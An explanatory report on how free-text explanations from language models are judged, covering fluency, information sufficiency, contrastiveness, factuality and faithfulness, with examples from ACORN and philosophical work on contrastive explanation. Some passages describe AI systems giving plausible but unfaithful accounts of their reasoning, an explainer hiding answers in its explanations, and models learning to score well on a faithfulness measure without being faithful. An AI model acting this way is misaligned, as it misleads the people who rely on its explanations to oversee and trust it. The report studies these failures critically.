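# Criteria for evaluating free-text explanations: faithfulness, factuality, fluency, information sufficiency and contrastiveness

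## What a free-text explanation is and what there is to judge in it

A free-text explanation is a justification of an answer written in ordinary sentences. People write them in exams and textbooks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write them when a user asks why, and often without being asked. Researchers also call them natural language explanations or free-text rationales. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, defines them as explanations that are not limited to the words of the input.

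The main alternative to a free-text explanation is a highlight, a selection of words or sentences from the input that are supposed to account for the answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from a task in which a system decides whether one sentence contradicts another. In the first sentence, a white race dog runs on a track; in the second, it runs around its yard. The correct label is "contradiction". A highlight could mark "track" and "yard" but could not state the fact that connects them, which the free-text explanation supplies: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

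That freedom makes free text harder to check. A researcher can test a highlight by deleting the marked words and seeing whether the model's answer changes. This does not work for a free-text explanation, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, because its sentences were never part of the input. The word "sufficient" also changes meaning, since a highlight is sufficient if the marked words alone lead to the same prediction, while people usually call a free-text explanation sufficient if it tells a reader enough.

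### How a model comes to produce one

The simplest order is for the model to answer first and then explain. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, instructed models to answer a question about a passage and then briefly justify the answer from the passage. The model has already answered when it starts the justification, so nothing in this order makes the answer depend on the reasons given.

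The explanation can also come before the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user tells the model to reason step by step before it answers, and that reasoning serves as the explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an older, stricter design in which one network writes an explanation and a second network picks the label from the explanation alone, without seeing the original sentences. This was meant to make a faithful explanation more likely, though the first network may still have settled on a label, in effect, before it wrote anything. Chain of thought is looser because the model can still use the question when it answers, and may take the answer from there instead of from its reasoning.

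A third possibility is that something other than the answering model produces the explanation. Hong and Roth altered parts of the input to find which sentences or words most influenced the answer, then put the result into words with a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") or had a second language model rewrite it. Researchers disagree about whether text from a separate model counts as a natural language explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) restricts the term to text with which a system justifies its own prediction, which is called a self-explanation in this report. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) treats a separate model as the typical source and chain of thought as the case where the answering model explains itself.

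How an explanation is produced affects how much it helps predict a model's other answers. Hong and Roth asked another language model to predict how Llama-3-8B, a small open model, would answer a new question about the same passage. Seeing Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 24 percentage points, compared with only 3 for a justification written after the answer. But much of the larger gain probably came from useful information about the passage, because Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of other models' answers by about 18 points on average.

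### One explanation, several verdicts

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,500 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. People wrote some of them, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote or polished others. Five crowd workers rated each explanation by answering eight questions about it.

One item asks what caused a woman to wake up. The options are that she took sleeping pills or that her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5's explanation calls the pills "a direct cause of awakening" and the snoring only an indirect one.

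By majority vote, the raters found this well written, related to the question, contrastive and free of unnecessary information. They also found it false and gave it 1 star out of 5. They said it added "some" new information, which is less than "sufficient" in ACORN's scheme. The table lists the five criteria and how the explanation fares on each.

| Criterion | What it asks | What the text has to be compared with | The sleeping-pills explanation |
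| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | Does the text read as well-formed, natural language? | Nothing outside the text | Passes |
| Information sufficiency | Does it give enough information, beyond the question and answer, to justify the answer? | The question and what a reader already knows | Falls short |
| Contrastiveness | Does it say why this answer is right rather than an alternative? | The other answers | Passes |
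| Factuality | Are its statements true? | The world | Fails |
| Faithfulness | Does it accurately represent how the model reached its answer? | The model | Unknown |

The explanation passes on contrastiveness, even though its contrast is nonsense, because raters were told to consider each criterion independently. Their guidelines, reprinted in Brassard (2025), *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, include a nearly identical case, in which an explanation that is contrastive but contains false information gets a "yes" for contrastiveness and a "no" for factuality. Raters were also told to count how much new information a text offers even if all of it is wrong.

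An explanation can also have good content but be badly written. One worked example in the guidelines explains why a pleasant smell reminded a woman of her childhood. It begins "Pleasant smell is a way of bring happiness." The model ratings give it 4 stars and mark it as factual and sufficiently informative, but badly written and not contrastive. The sleeping-pills text has better grammar but worse content. A single score would rank the two texts but wouldn't show what either writer should fix.

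Who can judge an explanation also depends on what the criterion compares the text with. A competent reader of English can judge fluency from the sentence about the pills alone. To judge whether the sentence is true, the reader has to know what sleeping pills do. To judge contrastiveness, the reader has to know the options, because the same sentence would no longer address the alternative if option (b) had been that a dog barked.

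Information sufficiency varies with the reader, and the ratings show some of this variation. The first version of *Acorn* (2024) reports average ratings instead of majority votes. The sleeping-pills explanation averages 1.4 for new information on a scale where 1 means "some" and 2 means "sufficient", so at least one of the five raters must have rated it sufficient. Its overall quality averages 1.6 stars, compared with a majority rating of 1. A related criterion, minimality, concerns the opposite fault, too much information. The guidelines give the example of someone who mentions that a mouse has four legs when explaining why it ate some cheese.

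Faithfulness differs from the other criteria because readers cannot judge it from the text of the explanation. If a different model had produced the same sentence about sleeping pills, the grammar, the truth of the claims and the contrast with snoring would be unchanged, but the sentence might describe one model's processing and not the other's. Even a false statement about pills could be a fairly faithful account of GPT-3.5's answer if the model chose the pills because it had somehow come to associate them with waking.

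ACORN's raters therefore judged which answer each explanation supports, rather than scoring faithfulness directly. A researcher can compare their judgment with the answer the model actually gave. If a model answers "snoring" and its explanation supports "sleeping pills", the explanation fails this check. Brassard calls a match a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness, since a model can write a supporting argument for an answer that it reached in a different way. Readers of the paper cannot make this check for the sleeping-pills item, because the published example includes the raters' judgment that the explanation supports (a) but not GPT-3.5's own choice. The check also does not apply to the explanations that people wrote, because there is no answering model to be faithful to.

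### Where the criteria came from

The first version of ACORN states that there is no consensus on which criteria to use. It takes fluency, information sufficiency and minimality from a 2020 survey by David Howcroft and colleagues of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text. ACORN sorts that survey's many criteria into two groups, one about the surface of the text and one about its content. Faithfulness comes from Zachary Lipton, who warned in 2018 that a system trained to produce explanations like those people give may produce plausible ones that do not describe its own decisions. For factuality, ACORN cites a 2023 survey by Vipula Rawte and colleagues on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things that are untrue. Contrastiveness comes from Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation. ACORN also keeps an overall star rating to cover whatever the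 specific questions miss.

The set is a practical compilation from four lines of research with different concerns. Nobody derived it from a theory of what a good explanation is, and there is no particular reason to expect the five criteria to be independent of each other or to cover everything. Brassard and colleagues also vary their emphasis. On the dataset's web page, they describe the ideal behind their ratings as fluent, sufficient, minimal and contrastive, which leaves out truth and faithfulness, and they add that quality can depend on the intended use.

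Other researchers list different criteria. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) cites six common ones from a survey by Lyu and colleagues, which include neither fluency nor factuality: plausibility, faithfulness, input sensitivity, model sensitivity, completeness and minimality. Sun uses three broad dimensions: faithfulness, plausibility (whether people find the explanation understandable and convincing) and utility (whether it helps them do something). In that scheme, human raters commonly assess fluency, informativeness and factual correctness, among other things, on the human-facing side, and faithfulness needs separate tests. The remark about consensus is gone from the revised ACORN paper, but Brassard repeated the point in 2025.

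### Two statistics

Raters score explanations on most of these criteria, so researchers can ask whether the raters agree with each other and whether a measure that takes less work would rank the explanations the same way.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled at random, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means more disagreement than expected by chance. ACORN's raters reached 0.87 on which answer an explanation supports but only 0.37 on whether it is well written, so the criterion that needs the least outside knowledge may not be the easiest to agree on.

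Spearman correlation compares two sets of scores for the same items, such as people's ratings and an LLM judge's (a language model that rates texts in place of a person). It replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no tendency to rise or fall together) to -1 (the reverse order). A judge that gave every explanation one star less than people did would still have a correlation of 1 with their ratings, so Brassard's description of a correlation of 1 as meaning identical labels is too strong.

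## Conceptual analysis: an explanation can be plausible and not faithful

The concern with faithfulness in ACORN goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (workshop paper 2016, journal version 2018). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He sorted the meanings into two groups, transparency and post-hoc interpretation.

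A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works. The person might be able to step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, make sense of each input and parameter separately, or understand the training procedure well enough to know it will settle on a solution. Post-hoc interpretation means getting useful information out of a model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. A system might show similar past cases, mark the part of an image that most affects the output, or produce a sentence.

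Free-text explanations are post-hoc in this sense, as are people's explanations of their own decisions. Nobody can follow how another person's brain works, and Lipton points out that people may use different processes to make a decision and to explain it.

### An explainer trained on what people said

Lipton's main example of a text explanation is a system by Samantha Krening and colleagues. One model learned to choose actions that would earn the most reward over time. A second model, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, turned the first model's internal representation of the situation into a verbal explanation of its strategy. Lipton warns that these explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear".

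Training rewards the explainer for matching what human players said, even when the agent acted for a different reason. Suppose that human players move left to avoid an enemy, while the agent moves left because leftward moves have usually scored points on that level. Training rewards the explainer for saying "I moved left to avoid the enemy". A true report about scoring would count as an error, because no human player said it. The explainer receives information from the agent, so some of its sentences may be accurate, but training does not reward that accuracy.

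Lipton extends the warning to any explanation optimised to satisfy people's subjective demands. Developers may end up, deliberately or not, with an algorithm that produces misleading but plausible explanations. He compares this to hiring and university admissions, where crediting decisions to "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He also asks how anyone could show that an explanation required by law is correct and not just appeasing.

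This is a good reason not to treat plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. But Lipton doesn't define faithfulness or say how to measure it, so researchers who take the criterion from him still have to work out what to test. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to commit to a specific definition. For post-hoc methods, he wants a clear objective and evidence that the explanations achieve it.

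### When an explanation does not need to be faithful

Lipton also allows that an explanation can be informative without showing how the model works. His example is a diagnosis model that points a doctor to similar cases. If the cases really are similar, the doctor learns something from them, even if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way.

Many free-text explanations describe the world rather than the model. For example, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is a statement about race tracks. A student who wants to know why two sentences contradict each other can check this statement and use it whether or not the model relied on it. So not every useful explanation has to be faithful.

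A plausible but unfaithful explanation becomes a problem when somebody uses it to draw a conclusion about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. An implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

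The same sentence can help the student and mislead the judge, and readers often can't tell which use it is fit for. Researchers also confuse the two uses. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that use chain-of-thought reasoning and had GPT-4o classify what each paper assumed about it. In 217 papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the assumption that the written reasoning describes the model's internal computation. The share was higher among medical papers (14 of 35). GPT-4o worked from excerpts, so these numbers are rough, but the assumption is clearly common.

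### Why readers cannot rate faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The distinction predates their work, but later papers usually cite their version. They criticize many researchers for conflating the two or not saying which they are evaluating, and they base some practical rules on the distinction.

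One rule is that evaluations of faithfulness should not use people's judgments of how good an explanation is. Raters need the explanation because they don't understand the model, so they can only compare the explanation with what they expect a sensible reason to look like, which measures plausibility. Training data has the same problem, because nobody can write the correct explanation of a process that nobody understands.

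This is slightly too strong as a claim about what people can know. A researcher who has planted a shortcut in a model knows something about how it works and can check whether the explanation mentions the shortcut. But the argument still rules out asking ordinary readers to score faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject using gold labels, the answers that a dataset counts as correct. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should describe what caused the model to give it. An evaluation that rewards explanations for pointing to the correct answer compares them with what the model should have done instead of what it did.

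An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important words in a text, but marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately shows what the model relied on. The same could happen with free-text explanations. A model might write more fluently when it is right, and its fluency would then help readers judge its answers regardless of what the explanations said.

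*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation must be able to fail a test of faithfulness. Some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, so their output doesn't describe the model. Readers' ratings have the same weakness, since they don't depend on which model produced the text.

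Plausibility is also ambiguous. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for grading explanations, collects several definitions. A plausible explanation may be one that seems logical and coherent to users, or one that convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. In a related idea from Tim Miller's work, the listener judges the stated facts to be true or likely. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another, since a reader may find an argument coherent and still disbelieve its premises. *Rubrik's Cube* also notes that rewarding explanations for being convincing might encourage deception, which is close to Lipton's worry.

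### How faithful, and to what

It is harder to say what it means for an explanation to reflect a reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition, so they identified the assumptions behind the tests researchers were using. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Others rely on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A third assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently, mainly matters for highlights.

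Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without defending them, and the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way is doubtful. One program could add two-digit numbers by carrying, and another could look up the sums in a table. They would give the same answers, but the explanation "I added the units and carried the one" would be true only of the first.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. Critics can therefore show that almost any method is unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and argued for judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or kinds of input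 but not for others. They left it to others to formalize this idea.

They suggest that a method should be "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". Whether a method meets that standard again depends on what the user wants the explanation for.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how much an explanation's purpose can matter. A US lender that refuses someone credit has to state the principal reasons. Suppose a model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score if they have both a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, but nothing if they have only one. It adds 3 points for late payments and 2.5 for recent credit inquiries. An applicant with all four problems is refused, and the refusal notice has room for two reasons.

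One established method assigns 2 of the joint 4 points to each factor, so the notice lists late payments and inquiries, which have larger shares. But all 4 points would disappear if the applicant had a longer credit history or used less credit, so correcting either of these would help more than correcting either of the listed problems. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

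In this example, everybody knows exactly how the model works, but people still disagree about which reasons to report. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that accuracy requires a definite claim. A list of factors doesn't make clear whether the claim is about how much each factor contributed or about what would change the outcome. They add that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves later called the requirement "vague and incomplete".

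Their analysis covers highlights and importance scores, not free text. Free text could do better because a sentence can state its claim explicitly, as in "With a longer credit history, you would have scored 4 points lower." But explanations rarely do this. For example, the sleeping-pills explanation in ACORN describes what causes waking, and readers have to guess what it implies about GPT-3.5.

### Leaving things out

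Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly for chain-of-thought reasoning. They call an explanation faithful if it is a correct simplified causal model of the computation. The explanation can omit some internal steps, but it must include all the causally important factors and how they relate.

They break this down into four properties:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
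- Causal dependence: the conclusion actually comes from the stated reasoning.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as logical correctness.

Soundness doesn't really belong on the list, because an explanation that accurately reports a model's bad reasoning is still faithful. For this reason, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, but they then describe the four properties as jointly necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as a separate criterion, as ACORN does with factuality.

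There is more disagreement about whether a faithful explanation must be complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds to an earlier statement of Barez's position and to tests in which researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the model reports using it. The paper argues that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Computation in these models is spread over many parts at once, so no step-by-step explanation could include all of it. What the explanation does mention may still have influenced the answer.

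This is right as far as it goes, and Barez and colleagues also accept that explanations simplify. They disagree about omissions that matter. An admissions officer who weighs both leadership and race might mention only leadership. That explanation would correctly tell an applicant that leadership counts, but it would mislead an investigator looking for discrimination. Calling it "incomplete" doesn't make it safer for the investigator to rely on. A graded measure should probably report accuracy and completeness separately, since an average would hide the difference between them.

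### Training models to explain themselves

If post-hoc explanations are unreliable, one response is to build models that are easier to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg were wary of this, because a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs testing like any other. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that neither approach has worked. In models described as inherently interpretable, often only one component is, and the rest is an ordinary neural network. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that look promising at first but don't hold up when tested properly.

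Madsen and colleagues want developers to keep general-purpose models but train them with explanation in mind. One way is to optimise a model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful to it. This can go wrong if the explainer learns to hide the answer in the explanation it passes to the predictor. Another way is to train a model on inputs with missing words, so that researchers can later delete the words it supposedly relied on and get a meaningful result. Both proposals are better suited to explanations that highlight parts of the input than to explanations written as sentences.

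Their third option is the self-explaining model, which includes chatbots. Its advantage over Krening's system is that the same network produces the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to the answer. But developers train it on people's ideas of what a good explanation looks like, and those people don't know how the model works. Madsen and colleagues conclude that such models learn to give very convincing explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Lipton makes the same argument about a system that uses separate models for the answer and the explanation.

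In 2024 they knew of no solution for self-explanations, and they suggested training models for faithfulness as well as for human preference. That would first require a good measure of faithfulness. If the measure were poor, a model could learn to score well on it without being faithful, much as it now learns to produce what people prefer.

### What label support can show

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness. Sun notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Label support, the proxy in *Acorn*, is one of the simplest. If a model gave answer B for certain reasons, those reasons must count in favour of B, so an explanation that argues for A can't be giving the model's reasons for B.

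Brassard found a clear case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation in Pythia-12B, a small open model. The question said that a patient was a close friend of the physician and asked which effect was more plausible, (A) the patient disclosed confidential information or (B) the patient filed a malpractice lawsuit. Pythia answered B but then gave a good explanation for A, saying that a close friend is more likely to confide in the doctor and that a lawsuit doesn't follow from the friendship. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave this explanation 4 stars out of 5 and rated it well written, factual, sufficiently informative and contrastive.

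Over 200 such questions, 57.5% of Pythia's explanations supported the answer it had given, 27.5% supported the opposite answer and 15% supported neither. Among the explanations that supported either answer, about 68% matched the model's choice, compared with about half expected if explanations were unrelated to answers. Of the 55 that supported the opposite answer, 48 supported the correct one. Brassard suggests that the model may have more knowledge than its 49% accuracy implies. Even if it does, those 48 explanations don't show why it picked the wrong letter.

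One possible exception is a model that reasons to A and then prints B by mistake. Its explanation could accurately describe everything up to the slip, and would be partly faithful if faithfulness is a matter of degree. But it wouldn't explain why the model printed B. Pythia gave its answers before its explanations, so a slip at the end of the written reasoning can't account for its mismatches.

Passing the check does not prove that an explanation is faithful. A program could pick answers at random, ask a language model to defend them, and pass every time. The check also stops being informative once every model passes. In Brassard's tests, GPT-4o answered 96.5% of the same 200 questions correctly, and all its explanations supported its answers, including the 7 wrong ones.

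The check relies on human readers in a way that Jacovi and Goldberg's argument allows, because raters only have to say which answer the text argues for, and they can do that without knowing anything about the model. But that answer has to be compared with the model's own answer. In its analysis of which ratings best predict an explanation's overall score, *Acorn* compares it with the dataset's answer label, which shows whether the explanation argues for the correct answer. If GPT-3.5 chose the sleeping pills, for instance, its explanation is consistent with its answer but fails this comparison, because the dataset's label is the snoring husband.

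For most of ACORN, no other comparison is possible, because no model had answered the question. GPT-3.5 generated 1,000 of the 3,500 explanations. People wrote the other 2,500, though GPT-3.5 polished the wording of 500 of them. Many of these 2,500 don't record how a person chose an answer either, because the writers of 750 of them, including 250 that GPT-3.5 polished, saw the question with the correct option already marked and had to justify it.

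## Philosophy and psychology: explanations answer "why this rather than that?"

The criterion of contrastiveness goes back to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a computer scientist's review of research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. Miller argued that AI researchers relied too much on their own intuitions about good explanations. The review first circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019.

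Miller draws four main conclusions. When people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. Explaining is also social, because the explainer takes account of what the listener already seems to know.

### How good the evidence is

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and presented the ones that seemed most relevant and current. The review therefore shows that each conclusion has some support, but not how many results contradict it. The kind of support also varies a lot.

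Slugoski and colleagues tested the social claim directly. They gave people a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Some participants believed the listener already knew about George, and others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite whatever they thought the listener didn't know.

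People also clearly select causes when they explain an event. Hilton found over 20 events and 30 causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, and nobody would list them all. The evidence on which causes people pick is less direct. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, people completed an "if only" sentence about the same crash. They tended to undo the victim's unusual route home if the story mentioned one, and his early departure if it mentioned that instead, even though the other driver was on drugs. But they were imagining how the crash might not have happened, which is not quite the same as explaining it.

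The claim that explanations are contrastive relies more on philosophical argument than on experiments, though some experiments support it. Miller claims that people request only contrastive explanations, but the review also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people sometimes ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. It therefore seems safer to say that explanations are usually contrastive.

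The claim about probabilities combines two ideas. The first is that a statistic makes a poor explanation. If a student asks why she got 50% on an exam, telling her that most students got about 50% doesn't help. The second is that people don't simply prefer the explanation most likely to be true. Lombrozo found that people gave probabilities some weight, but less than they should have, when explaining patients' symptoms that could come from one disease or from several at once. They favoured the single disease even when the combination was more likely, but this preference weakened when they learned how common each disease was, and weakened again when they saw the probability of having the diseases together.

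Most of this research is about how people explain accidents, illnesses and each other's behaviour. Miller expects the findings to carry over to AI, partly because people tend to treat artificial agents as if they had human traits. That is plausible, but few of the studies in the review tested it.

### Fact, foil and the Difference Condition

In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact (what happened) and Q is the foil (what did not happen). Both terms come from *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), by the philosopher Peter Lipton. He is a different person from Zachary Lipton, who warned about plausible but misleading explanations.

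The same fact can have many foils. Miller gives the example of asking "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" and being told "Because she was hot." This answer explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason both to open the door and to turn on the air conditioning.

Peter Lipton's Difference Condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. His later paper *Making a Difference* illustrates this with two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, this explains why he got paresis and Jones didn't. If both men had syphilis, it still caused Smith's paresis but doesn't explain why Jones didn't get it too.

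Identifying birds works in a similar way. Suppose a birdwatcher is explaining why a bird is a magpie and not a crow. Mentioning its black head and bill doesn't help, because crows have those too. Mentioning its white belly and long tail does, because a crow is black all over and has a shorter tail. If the alternative is a pied wagtail, which is also black and white with a long tail, the birdwatcher has to mention size instead, since a wagtail is much smaller. The features that explain the identification depend on which other bird the magpie is being compared with.

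The Difference Condition is about causes, so here it applies to the birdwatcher's judgment and not to the bird. A white belly causes the birdwatcher to call the bird a magpie, but it doesn't cause the bird to be one.

Peter Lipton thought that one advantage of contrastive explanations was that they make sufficiency easier to achieve. Listing enough causes to guarantee an event is extremely hard. Saying what made the difference between two similar cases is much easier, because the explanation can leave out everything they share. Information sufficiency therefore depends on the foil as well as the reader. "It has a white belly" may be enough to explain why a bird is a magpie rather than a crow, but not nearly enough to identify the bird from scratch.

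He also had no general rule for which absence counts as the missing counterpart, though it's usually obvious. Real cases tend to differ in many ways at once, and some of the differences may work against each other. The condition doesn't specify how many of these differences an explanation has to mention.

Computer scientists can make some of this more precise with structural causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing each variable from others. Miller describes a definition of cause by Halpern and Pearl that uses these models. Roughly, some facts caused an outcome if the facts and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred had the facts been different, and none of the facts is superfluous. In separate work from 2018, Miller extended this approach to contrastive questions. An explanation then pairs the values that led to the fact with the different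 values of the same variables that would have led to the foil. For the magpie and the crow, one such pair is a white belly and a black belly. He also distinguished between asking why one case turned out as it did instead of some other way and asking why two real cases turned out differently.

### Contrastive is not the same as counterfactual

People easily confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations because both refer to something that didn't happen. Miller distinguishes the foil in a contrastive explanation, which is a different outcome, from a counterfactual in the sense used in theories of causation, which is a situation where the cause is absent.

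Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "magpie". A contrastive explanation might be "It has a white belly, whereas crows are black all over." A counterfactual explanation might be "If the belly had been black, the system would have answered 'crow'." This counterfactual includes a foil, "crow", but it doesn't have to. For example, "If the belly had been black, the system would not have answered 'magpie'" doesn't specify what the system would have answered instead.

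The term "contrastive" is not used consistently. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, count an explanation as contrastive if it shows people what different data would have led to a different classification. That makes sense if the different classification is the one they had hoped for, such as a loan approval.

The counterfactual sentence is about the model, so a researcher can test it by editing the photograph and seeing whether the answer changes. The contrastive sentence, like the earlier one about race tracks and yards, is only about the world, so an explanation can be fully contrastive and still be unfaithful to the model.

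### Does contrast need its own theory?

Not all philosophers think that contrast is so important. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and argues that even if they were, traditional theories of explanation could handle contrast.

Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, describes an early version of Ruben's view, in which "P rather than Q" just means that P happened and that its happening prevented Q. We can explain both of these in the ordinary way, so "rather than" doesn't require a new kind of explanation.

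Peter Lipton replies, in an argument Gijsbers discusses, that explaining a contrast can be easier than explaining the fact alone. One evening he went to see the play *Jumpers* while another theatre was showing *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If Ruben were right, explaining the contrast would also explain why Lipton went out.

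Conversely, an ordinary explanation may fail to explain the contrast. Peter Lipton points out that a standard explanation of why the mercury rose in a thermometer assumes that the glass stayed intact, so it can't explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. Similarly, if a car is blowing black smoke, a complete list of the causes would include many that also make the engine run. The owner wants to know how the car differs from one that runs normally.

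We can rescue the traditional theories by taking the contrast for granted, as Christopher Hitchcock suggested. Given that Peter Lipton was going to see one of the two plays, his taste for contemporary drama explains in the ordinary sense why he saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers concludes that the two sides don't really disagree, because contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation that would cover every possible contrast and that nobody could ever finish.

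This seems right, so Ruben's objection does little to weaken the case for contrastiveness as a quality criterion. Even if contrast needs no theory of its own, a good answer still depends on what the listener is comparing the fact with. Hitchcock's version fits multiple-choice questions especially well, since readers assume that one of the listed options is correct.

### Does an explanation have to name the foil?

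Miller describes how people ask and answer questions, but the research doesn't support requiring every written explanation to mention an alternative. People often leave the alternative, or foil, out of the question, and listeners are good at working out what it is. There is no obvious reason why answers should be more explicit than questions.

One ACORN question is about what woke a woman up, with sleeping pills and a snoring husband as the options. The explanation "Loud snoring wakes people up" gives a reason that applies only to snoring. It doesn't mention the pills, but any reader who knows what sleeping pills do can infer why the answer is snoring rather than the pills.

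An explanation can also name the foil without explaining the difference. Miller complains that most AI research on contrastive questions misses this, and notes that two complete explanations, one for each outcome, don't take advantage of the contrast. A text could describe a magpie's whole appearance and then a crow's, and the reader would still have to find the relevant difference.

So it would be better to check whether the stated reason supports the alternative equally well than to check whether the text mentions the alternative. If the alternative is the air conditioning, Elizabeth's being hot fails this test because it supports both options equally, while the sentence about snoring passes.

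The test requires a known foil, which open-ended questions don't specify. Gijsbers recounts an old example in which a priest asked the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said it was because the money was there. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he didn't lead an honest life. Miller suggests that a system could assume by default that people are comparing the outcome with the normal case. That may often work, but raters could have different ideas of what is normal, so they might disagree about whether an explanation is contrastive even when they understand it in the same way.

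Another problem with applying this research to free-text explanations is that many of them are arguments. Miller borrows an example from Antaki and Leudar: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains why the water is hot if the listener already knows that it is; otherwise, it's an attempt to convince them. ACORN's explanations are often attempts to convince, because a reader may not yet accept the answer. We may not be able to learn what makes a good argument for an answer from research on how people choose causes for an event they already accept.

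The review does help connect several criteria that ACORN collected from separate places. Hilton argued that explanations should follow Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, which is close to factuality. They should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which covers information sufficiency and minimality. They should be relevant, which for a contrastive question means addressing the contrast. They should also be clear and orderly, which overlaps with fluency. Faithfulness has no obvious counterpart, since someone can follow all these rules and still be sincerely wrong about why they made a decision.

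### One foil shortens an explanation, several can lengthen it

A single foil helps keep an explanation short because it shows what to leave out. Miller illustrates this with a made-up system that classifies arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) by five features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
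| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

A full description of a fly takes five features. Explaining why something is a fly rather than a beetle takes only the number of eyes, because a fly has five and a beetle has two. The other four features are the same for both.

If we add the bee as a second foil, the explanation needs another feature, such as having two wings instead of four, because a bee also has five eyes. Adding the spider as well requires nothing more, because the number of eyes already rules it out. For some types, one feature rules out every foil. Only spiders have eight legs, for example, so the number of legs is enough to separate a spider from the other three.

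Adding a foil can lengthen the shortest adequate explanation but never shorten it, because any set of features that rules out the beetle, the bee and the spider also rules out the beetle alone. If the explanation has to name each foil and say how it differs, every added foil makes the text longer, even when one feature is enough to rule them all out.

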